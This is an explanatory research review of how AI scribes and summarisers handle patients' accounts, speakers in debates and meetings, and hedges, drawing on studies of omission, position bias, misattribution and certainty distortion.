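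Experts also preferred the leading language models' summaries to those written by human experts in *Afrispeech-Dialog* (2025), a test set of spontaneous English conversations. They rated the summaries blind and favoured the models' mainly because these kept more of the key facts. The human summaries ranked in the top three on only one of six criteria, recalling the diagnoses. If the experts who wrote them were in a hurry, they may have kept the diagnosis and dropped much of what led to it.

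The *Annals* study deserves the most weight on overall note quality because it tested the most tools with the most raters. It doesn't show how much of the patient's account survives, because a well-organised note can score highly even if it leaves out most of what the patient said.

### What happens to the patient's story

The Edinburgh review, published in September 2026, is the most pessimistic. It found that AI scribes' notes lose the patient's narrative, values and concerns. They also lose the small talk at the start of a visit, which can tell a clinician a lot, according to Medical Economics. The university's own summary, *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences*, attributes this to a tendency to prioritise clinical information. Only 13 of the 27 papers reviewed were empirical, and the reviewers acknowledge that their evidence on risks came mostly from opinion pieces. They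 may well be right, but they haven't shown how often these losses happen or whether clinicians' own notes lose less.

Yazdany, the rheumatologist whose scribe recorded the wrong decision about tacrolimus, has shown examples that point the other way. Before she used a scribe, her typical patient history was three short lines about skin lesions, joint pain and blood pressure. With a scribe, the history of a patient with lupus is several paragraphs long. It records that the patient cut her own dose while travelling, felt more tired and went back to the old dose. It also includes the patient's explanation for a black toenail, marked as hers by the phrase "which she attributes to", and the advice on sleep and food that she follows from a Chinese medicine practitioner.

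In Yazdany's examples, the scribe's notes included less of the clinician's reasoning. Her old plan for another lupus patient explained what worried her about a swelling and why she wanted to cut the steroids first, while the scribe's plan is a list of drugs and doses. She chose these notes to make a point, and they describe different visits, so they show what can happen rather than what usually does. But *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* reports a similar impression among clinicians in an online discussion, who widely agreed that scribes handle the patient's history well and the assessment and plan badly.

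Even a longer history can replace the patient's words with clinical terms. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, a clinician asked a simulated patient about hearing voices, and the scribe wrote "denied auditory hallucinations". The clinician was pleased with the translation, but it makes a plain question sound like a formal assessment, and the patient would probably not have answered in those words.

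The largest study of what scribes record covers 20,302 notes from annual check-ups in two Massachusetts hospital systems between February 2023 and February 2025. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) compared four matched groups of visits: visits with an AI scribe, visits with a human scribe, visits from the same period with no scribe, and visits from before the hospitals introduced AI scribes. The model GPT-4o read each note and estimated the level of psychiatric symptoms in six domains. The estimates were modestly higher for AI-scribed notes in all six.

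Doctors using AI scribes nevertheless did less about those symptoms. *AI Scribes Note More Psychiatric Symptoms, Lead to Less Diagnosis, Treatment* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that 14% of visits with an AI scribe led to a depression diagnosis, an antidepressant or a referral, compared with 17% of other visits. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of any of these steps were 17% lower with an AI scribe than at visits without a scribe in the same period. Human scribes made no clear difference to those odds.

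Castro and colleagues suggest that automating the note may make clinicians less active, much as pilots lose proficiency when they rely on autopilot. If so, a symptom could get into the record without the doctor paying it much attention. Alternatively, the extra symptoms may have been too mild to need action, or doctors may have chosen to use a scribe with patients who needed less help.

The study also can't show that scribes keep more of what patients say, because it had no recordings. Patients may have said more with a scribe running, the scribe may have included more of what they said, or its wording may have led GPT-4o to rate ordinary complaints as more severe. Even so, the higher level of recorded symptoms in all six domains counts against the idea that scribes simply leave the patient's account out of the note.

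### The comparison nobody seems to have made

No published study appears to have compared how well AI notes keep what patients raise with how well they keep what clinicians raise. In *Beyond Time Saved*, Ekstrom (2026) examined six prominent evaluations of scribes in real clinics and found that none made a structured comparison of how well AI and human notes preserve the patient's narrative. She chose the six as illustrations, so other evaluations may have made this comparison, and hospitals may have unpublished results.

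Researchers could sort the issues in AI drafts by who raised them first, as Weiner and colleagues did with notes that clinicians wrote themselves. Ideally, they would compare each draft with the clinician's own note on the same visit and the version the clinician signed. They could then see whether an issue was missing from the draft, whether the clinician put it back, and whether the clinician would have included it without the software.

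It is hard to predict how much of a patient's account an AI scribe will keep. A scribe works from both sides of the conversation and doesn't tire during a long story, which should help patients. But patients often mention things briefly, indirectly or in the middle of something else, and a model that has learned what clinical notes usually look like may treat those remarks as background.

The census offers only limited evidence on whether scribes omit more of what patients say or more of what clinicians say. Its second largest group of omissions consisted of working diagnoses that the clinician had stated aloud but that were missing from one scribe's notes, so scribes do lose clinicians' contributions too. But the census filtered errors by clinical importance, which would tend to exclude patients' worries from the count and so skew the comparison.

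### From author to editor

A doctor who signs an AI draft is responsible for a note they didn't write. The Edinburgh reviewers describe this as a shift from author to editor. Doctors who write their own notes may leave out something they heard, deliberately or not, but those editing a draft have to notice what is missing from a fluent page, often with the next patient waiting. *Clinician as editor* (2024), an essay in *The Lancet*, warned that notes which already look complete "will be hard to resist".

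At Davis, the vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words, with individual averages ranging from 1.9% to 69.3%, and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Light editing could mean that the drafts were good or that nobody read them closely, and the data don't show which. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), told Medical Economics that after 49 perfect notes he would not be fully attentive to the fiftieth. UCSF has no technical check that a physician has read a note before signing it.

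Doctors rarely report the errors they notice. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, examined feedback on 50,123 visits at UCSF, where 415 of 470 physicians left no comments. Of the 390 comments about safety, 59 concerned the documentation of discussions, including what patients had decided about surgery, and 37 concerned statements attributed to the wrong person or confusion about who was present. Dai and colleagues call these counts warning signs rather than error rates, and they can include only errors that a doctor caught.

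Catching a scribe's errors and omissions also depends on remembering the visit. For *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (2026), Huang, Jelich and colleagues interviewed 17 family doctors in the Toronto area in autumn 2024. All 17 described the burden of transcription errors, and five said they remembered patients less well when they used a scribe. One said that an unfamiliar detail in a note was about equally likely to be something the scribe had invented or something the patient had said that the doctor hadn't heard.

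Writing notes also used to remind some doctors to ask questions. One of the Toronto doctors would notice that a note looked short while the patient was still in the room, and realise that a whole set of questions was missing. Wachter describes the same habit. If the scribe removes that prompt, the patient may never get the chance to give that part of their account.

Yazdany doesn't use the scribe's assessment and plan, because for her, writing them is part of thinking. This division of work seems sensible, but it means that the doctor writes the part of the note containing the doctor's views, while software writes the patient's account and a human only checks it. Whether the patient loses by this depends on how carefully the doctor used to write that account. For Yazdany's patients, the software's version was much fuller.

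### Talking in front of a scribe

Several of the Toronto doctors thought patients talked more freely when the doctor wasn't typing. Ten of the 17 said a scribe helped them listen, and 11 said it allowed a looser conversation, in which patients could move between topics and the scribe would organise the topics afterwards. One reported that mental health patients felt more heard. Huang and colleagues did not interview the patients, however, and doctors may misjudge how well they listen.

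Seven of the doctors had also seen or suspected patients holding back. One man did not want a sensitive matter recorded even after the doctor promised to delete the recording. The doctor thought he didn't want anyone else to form an opinion of him or write a note about him. The Edinburgh reviewers warn that patients may avoid mentioning substance use, domestic violence or mental health when a scribe is running.

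General surveys don't show how common this is, because a patient can be comfortable with a scribe for a sore knee and still not want one there for a conversation about drinking. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* found that 74.8% of patients were comfortable with their doctor using a scribe, and Medical Economics reports that fewer than 10% declined one in a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles.

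Patients may also have to explain things they would normally leave unsaid. When a patient says "It hurts here", the doctor can see where they are pointing, but the scribe has only the audio, so some doctors now ask patients to name the place or name it themselves. Other matters go unspoken because both people already know them. One doctor discussed weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure with a patient who had metastatic cancer, and the cancer was missing from the note.

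Some doctors leave the scribe off when they expect a difficult conversation. Collections of AI notes may therefore include too few visits where the patient's account is most delicate, making scribes look better at handling such accounts than they are. This habit could also explain some of the treatment gap that Castro and colleagues found, if doctors in Massachusetts tended to switch the scribe off for patients in distress.

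Comparing a note with its transcript can't show what a patient decided not to say. To measure that, researchers could switch scribes on and off at random and compare how often patients bring up drinking or violence at home. The doctors would have to keep the count themselves, because the comparison only works if the visits without a scribe aren't recorded.

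## Which speakers get into summaries of debates and meetings

An AI scribe is unlikely to leave the patient or the clinician out of a note completely, but a short summary of a parliamentary debate may not mention some speakers. A summariser has an inclusion bias if it systematically leaves out some speakers or groups more than others.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025), in which language models summarised 50 European Parliament debates. The debates contained 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers from seven party groups. They date from 2005 and 2006 because the researchers needed official translations to compare with the original speeches, and Parliament stopped publishing those translations after that parliamentary term.

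Five models wrote the summaries: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two much smaller open models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3. Each model summarised every debate using four methods, once from the English translation and once from the multilingual transcript, for a total of 2,000 summaries.

### Rebuilding each speech from the summary

A debate summary should make clear both what people said and who said it. To test for both, Cunningham and colleagues gave each summary to another model, Qwen3, and asked it to use only the summary to extract the issues, positions, arguments and proposals attributed to one named speaker. They then compared this reconstruction with the original speech. If the summary had left the speaker out, Qwen3 had nothing to extract. If it had credited her argument to a colleague, the argument appeared in his reconstruction instead of hers.

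For the comparison they used BERTScore, which matches words by meaning rather than spelling. A close match scores near 1 and an empty reconstruction scores 0. For a debate with n speeches, the average per-speaker fidelity is:

Fidelity = (1/n) × [BERTScore(speech 1, reconstruction 1) + … + BERTScore(speech n, reconstruction n)]

The method depends on Qwen3 extracting the right things, which it seems to do. Three expert annotators checked its extractions for 30 speakers and judged 96% of them accurate. The researchers also had three other models do the reconstruction on a sample of 147 speeches, and the scores from any two models correlated at 0.74 or higher.

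### Why ordinary scores miss a lost speaker

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a debate about office spending. John strongly supports spending more on doughnuts, Paul thinks the proposal is a waste of money, and Ringo wants to spend the money on pastries. The researchers scored four summaries of the debate in three ways.

| Summary | ROUGE-2, whole debate | BERTScore, whole debate | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
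|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's positions swapped | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Accurate paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words that two texts share. An accurate paraphrase shares hardly any with the original, so it scores close to zero. The swapped version scores far higher because it reuses most of the original wording, even though it attributes each man's arguments to his opponent. BERTScore allows for rewording, but on the whole debate it still ranks the paraphrase last. The score depends mainly on whether the content appears somewhere in the summary, and little on which speaker it is attributed to.

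Scoring each speaker separately ranks the paraphrase slightly above both faulty summaries. The average also becomes less sensitive to a missing speaker as the number of speakers grows. Leaving out Ringo lowers the score by about a third, since (0.77 + 0.77 + 0) / 3 is 0.51, but in a debate of 25 speeches, leaving out one speaker would lower it by only about 4%. The individual scores are therefore more useful than the average, and the researchers analysed those.

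The measure probably still has trouble detecting when a summary reverses a speaker's view. If a summary changed "John supports more money for doughnuts" to "John opposes more money for doughnuts", nearly every word would still match his speech, and BERTScore could rate the reconstruction highly. The measure should be better at detecting when a summary leaves a speaker out.

The general impression that a summary is good is also an unreliable sign that it represents both speakers. Ebert, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, hid every turn by one of the two people in a conversation and found that models could still produce high-quality summaries from the other person's half. Replies reveal a lot about what the hidden speaker said. If a customer says "Tuesday, then", somebody probably offered Tuesday. But the model has no access to any reason the hidden speaker gave unless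 the other person referred to it.

### Speaking in the middle

For each model, Cunningham and colleagues fitted a curve relating fidelity to the point in the debate at which somebody spoke. Their published coefficients imply roughly these scores when a model reads the whole debate and summarises it in one step:

| Model | Start of debate | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
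| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

GPT-5 had the smallest order effect, although it still represented later speakers less well, and the decline was statistically significant. The Claude models represented early speakers best. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured speakers at the end, and their summaries omitted many of the people who spoke mid-debate. Ramnath and colleagues found that summaries of much shorter conversations also covered the middle poorly.

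The choice of model mattered at least as much as speaking order. A speaker halfway through the conversation was better represented in GPT-5's summaries than the best-placed speaker was in those by Haiku 4.5, Phi-4 or Gemma 3. Some of that lead could be due to length, since a longer summary has more room for everybody.

Part of the order effect may be reasonable, because a summary that favours the start and end of a debate may be favouring the people who matter most to the outcome. European Parliament debates usually open with the member responsible for a report or with the Commission, followed by the party groups' lead speakers, and the Commission often replies at the end.

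Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues (2025), in *Not Lost After All*, raise this objection to research on position effects in general. They argue that important content tends to sit in particular places, and that matching words leads researchers to misjudge where a summary's material came from. Using a better matching method, they found that five older models drew more on the later parts of news stories and chats than human summarisers did. Of their two criticisms, only the one about importance applies to the parliamentary study.

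Even so, their experiments show that order matters somewhat. They had models summarise two joined texts, then swapped the texts and had the models summarise them again. The swap significantly changed how many of a text's sentences the models drew on in 13 of 15 tests, though the average change was always less than one sentence.

*Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) separated order from importance more fully. Ma had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, with each set in all six orders. In each set, one article supported abortion rights, one opposed them and one was neutral. The prompt asked for an overview that fairly represented all sides. The summaries most resembled whichever article came first. The content can't explain this, because every article appeared in every position in the order. But the difference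 was only 0.02 to 0.04 in BERTScore, and two other measures showed no significant effect.

It isn't clear how any of this changes with the length of the conversation. In *PoSum-Bench*, Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues (2025) tested ten small open models on 2,773 conversations and found strong position effects in short ones and almost none in long meetings. They warn that the summaries of long meetings may have covered too little to reveal a preference. Their measure of effect size also looks unreliable for short conversations, where mock summaries copied entirely from the first 15% of the text scored about the same as ordinary ones.

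Newer models probably do better. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that position effects are worst in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and nearly disappear when a model reasons at length before answering. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 are well under that size. All five models in the parliamentary study date from 2025 or earlier, so its figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect today, whether in debates or when an assistant summarises its own conversation history.

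### Language and party

Speakers of less widely used languages also fared worse. Cunningham and colleagues grouped languages by their number of Wikipedia articles, as a stand-in for how much text in each language a model has learned from. The gap between languages was clear in the Claude models. The researchers detected no gap for mid-debate speeches in Phi-4 and Gemma 3, because those scores were already so low. Speaking order had a bigger effect than language in every model.

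They found that the language gap remained when the models worked from the official English translations, though they had expected it to disappear. They suggest this is because Parliament often translated through a third language and lost something in the process. The measurement could also be at fault, because they always compared the reconstruction with the speech in its original language, using software that they acknowledge is less reliable for languages with little available text. A speech in one of those languages could therefore score badly even if the summary represented it perfectly. Comparing the reconstructions with the English translations as well would help to settle this.

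Summaries by both Claude models represented left-of-centre speakers more fully than other speakers. Phi-4 showed the same lean, but only with methods that stopped it from ignoring most of the middle of the debate. The researchers describe no such lean for GPT-5 or Gemma 3.

To find out whether the disadvantaged parties' points were omitted or misrepresented, they split BERTScore into recall and precision. Recall measures how much of the original speech reached the summary, so low recall indicates omission. Precision measures how much of what the summary attributes to a speaker is supported by the speech, so low precision indicates invention or distortion. Left-of-centre parties had the advantage in recall, which suggests the summaries mostly omitted the other parties' points rather than misreporting them.

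That conclusion is a little less secure than it looks. The researchers gave speakers whom a summary ignored a precision of 1, which is reasonable because the summary had said nothing false about them. But suppose a model mentions every speaker from one party and only half the speakers from another, with a precision of 0.6 for each speaker it mentions. The first party averages 0.6 and the second 0.8, so the party whose speakers are left out more often appears to be summarised more accurately. The party analysis also adjusted for when people spoke but not for how long they spoke or how concrete they were, and either could differ between parties.

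### Minority opinions and unequal portraits

Public consultations raise the same problem on a larger scale, with hundreds of contributors in an order nobody chose. The 2025 study *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested 18 models on this. It collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and then rated how well a summary represented it. The researchers trained a small model on these ratings and used it to score the summaries from all 18 models. They found that the summaries consistently underrepresented minority views.

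The judging model's scores correlated with people's ratings at only about 0.48. The next best model tested reached about 0.20, but 0.48 is still low enough that small differences between summarisers' scores may mean little.

*Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) measures unfairness in a single summary separately from unfairness in a summariser. Equal Coverage measures whether each group has the same chance of getting into a particular summary. Coverage Parity measures whether the same groups are underrepresented across a whole collection. A model that favoured the left in half its summaries and the right in the other half would do well on Coverage Parity but badly on Equal Coverage, and someone who read only one summary would still get a biased one.

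Removing parameters from a model to reduce the computing power it needs can make its summaries less fair without any obvious loss of quality. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *Less Is More?*, did this to three small models and had them summarise political tweets and product reviews. Fairness generally fell as they removed more parameters, sometimes while ordinary quality scores stayed about the same. They count a summary as fair if it represents groups either equally or in proportion to their numbers, and these two standards can conflict.

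Even a summary of one person's account can misrepresent it or leave out important parts. In *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), psychology experts rated three small models' summaries of people's life stories. They generally rated summaries of white people's and women's stories as more faithful than those of others, although one model didn't fit this pattern. Summaries of one interview consistently left out the death of the speaker's brother.

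### Asking for fairness, or changing the task

Cunningham and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, an instruction to "give equal attention to all speakers", but it made no significant difference to the order effect in any model. GPT-5's summaries got worse. Its implied score for a mid-debate speaker fell from 0.42 to 0.28, and the scores for speakers at the start and end also fell.

The paper doesn't explain the failure, but the instruction sets a goal without giving the model a method. The model still has to read about 25 speeches in order and decide what to keep as it writes, with no separate step to check who is missing. GPT-5 may also have taken "equal attention" to mean a brief mention for everyone, which would leave less detail about each speaker.

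Hierarchical summarisation instead changes the task by having the model first summarise each speech on its own under fixed headings (issue, position, argument and proposal), plus a headline and a few quotations. In the simpler version, the model then combines these summaries into one. In the longer version, it first writes four intermediate summaries, one each for everybody's positions, the issues, the arguments and the proposals, and combines those.

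The longer version reduced the order effect in all five models. The simpler one had no significant effect on this in the Claude models. In Phi-4 it mostly helped the people who spoke last, whose implied score rose from 0.19 to 0.55, while the score for those in the middle stayed at 0.08. So summarising each speech separately isn't enough. Sorting the material by theme probably matters because the model no longer reads a long run of speeches in order in the final step.

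Some of the extra evenness came from lower scores for early speakers. With Sonnet 4, the longer method raised the implied score for the middle of a debate from 0.17 to 0.26 but lowered it for the start from 0.46 to 0.38. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on whether every speaker deserves equal space.

The gaps between languages and between parties remained. If a Latvian speech loses half its argument in translation, or a model summarises one party's speeches less fully, combining the results more carefully can't restore what is missing.

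Prompts can help when they give the model a task to do before it summarises. In *REFER* (2025), Huang, Fayek and Zhang got fairer summaries by asking models to express opinions as frequencies, meaning how many people out of the total hold each view. Larger models benefited most. Smaller ones may struggle with the counting, according to *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026).

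*MoDS* (Balepur, Siu and colleagues, 2025) runs the summary like a panel discussion. One model, acting as moderator, plans the topics, chooses the relevant documents for each and writes a question tailored to each document. The system then uses a separate prompt for each document to answer the question from that document, with points for and against, and collects the answers in an outline before writing the summary. On debatable questions such as whether law school is worth it, its paragraphs on each topic scored at least 38% better for coverage and balance than those from the best existing methods, including a hierarchical one.

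However, the test counted which documents the summary cited, and a summary can cite a document without representing it well. The moderator also creates a new way for somebody to be left out, because a document it doesn't choose for a topic contributes nothing on that topic. All the systems in that comparison used a version of GPT-4 from 2023, so the gains might be smaller with a current model.

### Meetings at work

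A parliamentary transcript names every speaker, but meeting software, like an AI scribe, often has to work out who is talking. Meeting summaries usually end with a list of who has agreed to do what, so a mistake can assign a task to the wrong person.

In *OSynth*, Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), who work for the AI meeting-notes company Otter.ai, measured how often models assign those tasks to the right person. Real meetings rarely come with a complete record of who everybody is and what they agreed, so the team generated artificial ones with invented companies, staff and projects, and synthetic voices. They tested two sets of models on 238 meetings, first with only the audio and then with more of the background an office tool might have.

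| What the software had | Tasks assigned correctly, OpenAI models | Tasks assigned correctly, Gemini models |
|---|---|---|
| Audio of the meeting | 49% | 7% |
| Audio and its own notes on earlier meetings | 50% | 7% |
| All of that plus staff names, voice samples, emails and slides | 69% | 63% |

The two columns aren't comparable, because the researchers gave the OpenAI models credit for a partly correct name but required an exact match from Gemini. The low scores from audio alone are partly unavoidable, since software can't transcribe a surname that nobody says. In one example, the OpenAI system assigned a task to "Bevan", then to "Devin" once it had its earlier notes, and correctly named Devon Ashby only when it had the full background. Even with the full background, about three in ten tasks went to the wrong person.

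A reader would have had little reason to suspect these errors. When the OpenAI system had only the audio, it got about half the names wrong, yet the model grading its summaries gave them an average of 4.6 out of 5 for coherence. The average for faithfulness was lower, at 3.1, but a reader would hardly infer from that score that half the tasks might have the wrong name on them.

Artificial meetings may be tidier than real ones, although people shown short excerpts identified the artificial transcript only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The bigger limitation is that the task score covers only what people agreed to do. A summary could leave out someone who opposed the plan and left with no task, and the score would not change.

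## What happens to hedges and expressions of doubt

A summary can include a speaker, credit her correctly and still make her sound surer than she was. "Attributed to new tablet" left out both the dizzy woman's doubt and her clinician's.

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) traces the study of hedges to the linguist George Lakoff, who argued in 1973 that many statements are true to a degree rather than simply true or false. Fraser added in 2010 that hedges let speakers show how committed they are to the truth of what they say. But people also hedge in conversation when they have no doubts.

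### Memory, cause and politeness

Suppose the clinician asks the dizzy woman how many doses she has missed, and she says "about three, I think". If the note says "missed three doses", the next clinician has less reason to count the tablets left in the packet. Fox and colleagues found a similar case in their census of AI scribes. A patient recalled an HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, of about 7.7%, and the note gave a definite 7.0%. Besides getting the number wrong, the note left out "about", which makes the error harder to catch because a reader is more likely to look up a figure that somebody only half remembers.

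The woman is also unsure what caused her dizziness. She suspects the tablet, and the clinician thinks it could be the tablet or dehydration. Their hedges leave room for a second explanation, which may be why the clinician ordered blood tests. A colleague who reads that the tablet caused the dizziness might change the tablet and never follow up the results. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) instructs an automated note checker to count it as an error if a note assumes a diagnosis that the doctor was still evaluating.

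A patient who disagrees with her clinician might say, "I wonder if I should maybe stop it for a bit." She knows what she wants but finds it awkward to contradict a doctor. Removing the hedge from the summary does little harm, because "prefers to stop until cause known" is closer to what she means, even though it is firmer than what she said. Keeping the hedge could be worse, since "unsure whether to continue" would present her objection as indecision. The bigger danger is that the model doesn't recognise such a soft objection and leaves it out.

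So requiring a summary to copy every hedge would preserve her doubts about her memory and the cause but misrepresent her wishes. People use "I think" and "maybe" in all three cases, and a model working from a transcript lacks the tone of voice that often tells them apart.

Research on summaries has concentrated on doubts about facts and causes. *Aligning Uncertainty* (Kolagar and Zarcone, 2024) was an early study of whether GPT-4's summaries kept the uncertainty in articles and blog posts. It sorts uncertain expressions into five types, including uncertainty about facts, beliefs ("He believes that the Earth is flat") and conditions ("If it rains, we'll stay in"), but not politeness.

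### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often language models change how sure a text sounds when they rewrite it. They call this certainty distortion and define it as a share:

Certainty distortion = rewrites whose certainty differs from the original ÷ all rewrites

An increase and a decrease count equally, and so do a slight change and a large one.

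Scoring the certainty of each text separately didn't work well. A classifier trained on people's ratings gave one scientific sentence a certainty score of 0.997. When the researchers changed "suggested" to "strongly support", the score rose only to 0.999 because it was already so close to the maximum.

They therefore showed another model, GPT-5.4 mini, the original and the rewrite together, without saying which was which. It had to decide which text stated its main finding more confidently, and whether the difference was clear or slight. It could also answer that there was no clear difference. They then asked again with the order swapped, and counted the pair as a tie if the two answers favoured different texts.

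To check this judge, 129 people compared pairs from a set of 240. Their agreement with one another was only about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's answers correlated with the group's average at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical participant. The judge is therefore a better guide to general opinion than a typical person, but people often disagree about which of two sentences sounds surer, and for small differences there may be no right answer.

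The judge can also report differences where none were intended. In an earlier trial, the researchers used 100 pairs that other models had written to express equal certainty. GPT-5.4 mini reported an increase in certainty in nine pairs and a decrease in four. Some of those pairs may have differed, but the trial suggests that some of the measured distortion comes from false alarms.

### How often models change it

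Five models rewrote 397 single sentences from scientific papers and 800 from the findings in chest X-ray reports. The researchers chose half of the X-ray sentences for expressing uncertainty. The models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the scientific sentences as if for the *New York Times* and the X-ray sentences in plain language for a patient.

| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, simplified | Average |
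|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 38% | 44% | 26% | 13% | 30% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43% | 58% | 31% | 18% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 75% | 29% | 20% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60% | 75% | 24% | 27% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64% | 69% | 38% | 26% | 49% |

Most of these changes were slight. The 75% includes every sentence that sounded even a little more or less sure than the original. When Belem and colleagues counted only clear differences, the distortion rate in the news rewrites fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%, depending on the model.

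The direction of the changes in certainty is more worrying than the amount. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it, but GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 raised and lowered it about equally often on scientific sentences. On X-ray sentences, Llama 3.3 lowered certainty more often than it raised it, while GPT-5.4 nano raised it three times as often as it lowered it.

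Uncertain sentences have more room to gain certainty than to lose it, so if most of the sentences were uncertain, we would expect models to raise certainty more often than they lowered it. To allow for this, Belem and colleagues compared the least certain quarter of the scientific sentences with the most certain quarter. All the models except GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty in 50% to 75% of the least certain sentences but lowered it in only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones.

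In one X-ray report, the radiologist wrote that the outline of the heart "appears top normal in size", meaning it seemed to be at the upper end of the normal range. One model paraphrased this as "The heart is a normal size." This is easier to read, but it leaves out the radiologist's caution and the fact that the heart was nearly too big.

Shortening explains some of the increase, since hedges take up words. But in news rewrites within one word of the original's length, several models still raised certainty about half the time, partly by choosing stronger verbs such as "discovered". Belem and colleagues also tested whether models strengthen claims they already agree with, and found no meaningful connection. Two explanations they haven't tested are that models copy the habits of science journalism and that training on people's preferences rewards answers that sound decisive.

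Larger models from the same companies didn't solve the problem. In news rewriting, distortion was 56% for Claude Opus 4.7, 70% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 46% for the full-size GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 raised certainty in only 15% of its rewrites, so it must have lowered it in about 31%. A speaker it summarised would more often sound too hesitant than too sure. The researchers ran these tests between March and May 2026, so they don't cover later models.

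### Whole documents

Belem and colleagues also had the five smaller models paraphrase 500 academic abstracts and summarise each in one sentence. Certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the claims they could match to the original, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. In full sets of X-ray findings, certainty changed in only 2% to 5% of the matched sentences. They have not checked these results against people's judgements, as they did for single sentences.

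In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) found far heavier losses in clinical documents. They took 1,200 texts from discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports, and used word lists to find 9,184 phrases such as "possible pneumonia", in which a clinician shows how likely something is. Three models wrote summaries for the next clinician and plain-language versions for patients. The models kept the original level of certainty for only 34% to 46% of the conditions they mentioned, and stated about two in five as definite.

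They also left out many conditions. In the summaries for clinicians, 50% to 55% of the conditions remained, and 43% to 46% of those had the right level of certainty. Multiplying each model's two figures shows that a little under a quarter of the original phrases kept both the condition and its level of certainty.

The true loss may be smaller. The word lists probably missed some hedges that the models had reworded. When two of the researchers checked a sample of the original phrases, the lists had identified only 82% correctly. About a third of the phrases were plain negatives, such as "no pneumonia", which express no doubt.

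One study's figure is 2% to 5% and the other's is more than half, partly because the researchers counted different things. Belem and colleagues counted every sentence they could match, and most sentences in X-ray findings express little doubt. Du and colleagues counted only phrases containing wording from their lists, so their figure comes closer to measuring what happens to hedges.

The models can often recognise hedges that they fail to keep. When Du and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash short extracts and asked how certain each condition was, it chose the correct level out of five 78% of the time. They suggest that a model writing a summary prioritises brevity and fluency over keeping the hedge. A general comparison with the original won't reveal the loss, since the summaries and rewrites scored around 82% on BERTScore, the measure of similar meaning that Cunningham and colleagues adapted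 for debates.

### Rewriting a rewrite

One text often becomes the source for the next. A scribe's note may be the basis for a referral letter, which the specialist may quote in a reply. Belem and colleagues simulated this by having each model paraphrase its own output five times, and they compared every version with the original.

Most of the change in scientific sentences came in the first rewrite, and the amount stayed fairly level after that. X-ray sentences kept becoming more certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one rewrite and 40% after five. Across the models, the share with raised certainty grew by 13 to 20 percentage points between the first rewrite and the fifth, while the share with lowered certainty hardly changed.

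A hedge can disappear in steps small enough that each looks harmless. In one chain, a report that there "could be" tiny pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) became a statement that they "may be present" and later that they "are present". Someone who compared each version only with the previous one might have accepted the first change.

The X-ray sentences may have drifted for longer because they had more hedges to lose. They contained 4.84 hedges or similar markers per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific sentences. But the two sets differ in many other ways, and Belem and colleagues don't treat this as proof. They also point out that nobody has tested people on the same chain of rewriting, so we don't know whether people would drift less.

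### Settings and instructions

The temperature setting controls how much chance enters a model's choice of each next piece of text. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely option. In Belem and colleagues' tests on scientific sentences, this increased distortion by 9% to 20%, mostly by raising certainty further.

Instructions helped more. When Belem and colleagues told the models to do all three of the following, preserve the meaning, not hallucinate and preserve the degree of certainty, average distortion fell from 51% to 40% in scientific paraphrases and from 64% to 42% in news rewrites. The instruction about certainty also made increases and decreases in certainty roughly equal, which the other two had not done.

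About four in ten rewrites sounded either more certain or less certain than the original. If the two errors were equally common, the average over thousands of summaries would look fair, but that wouldn't help a patient whose doubt was left out of the note.

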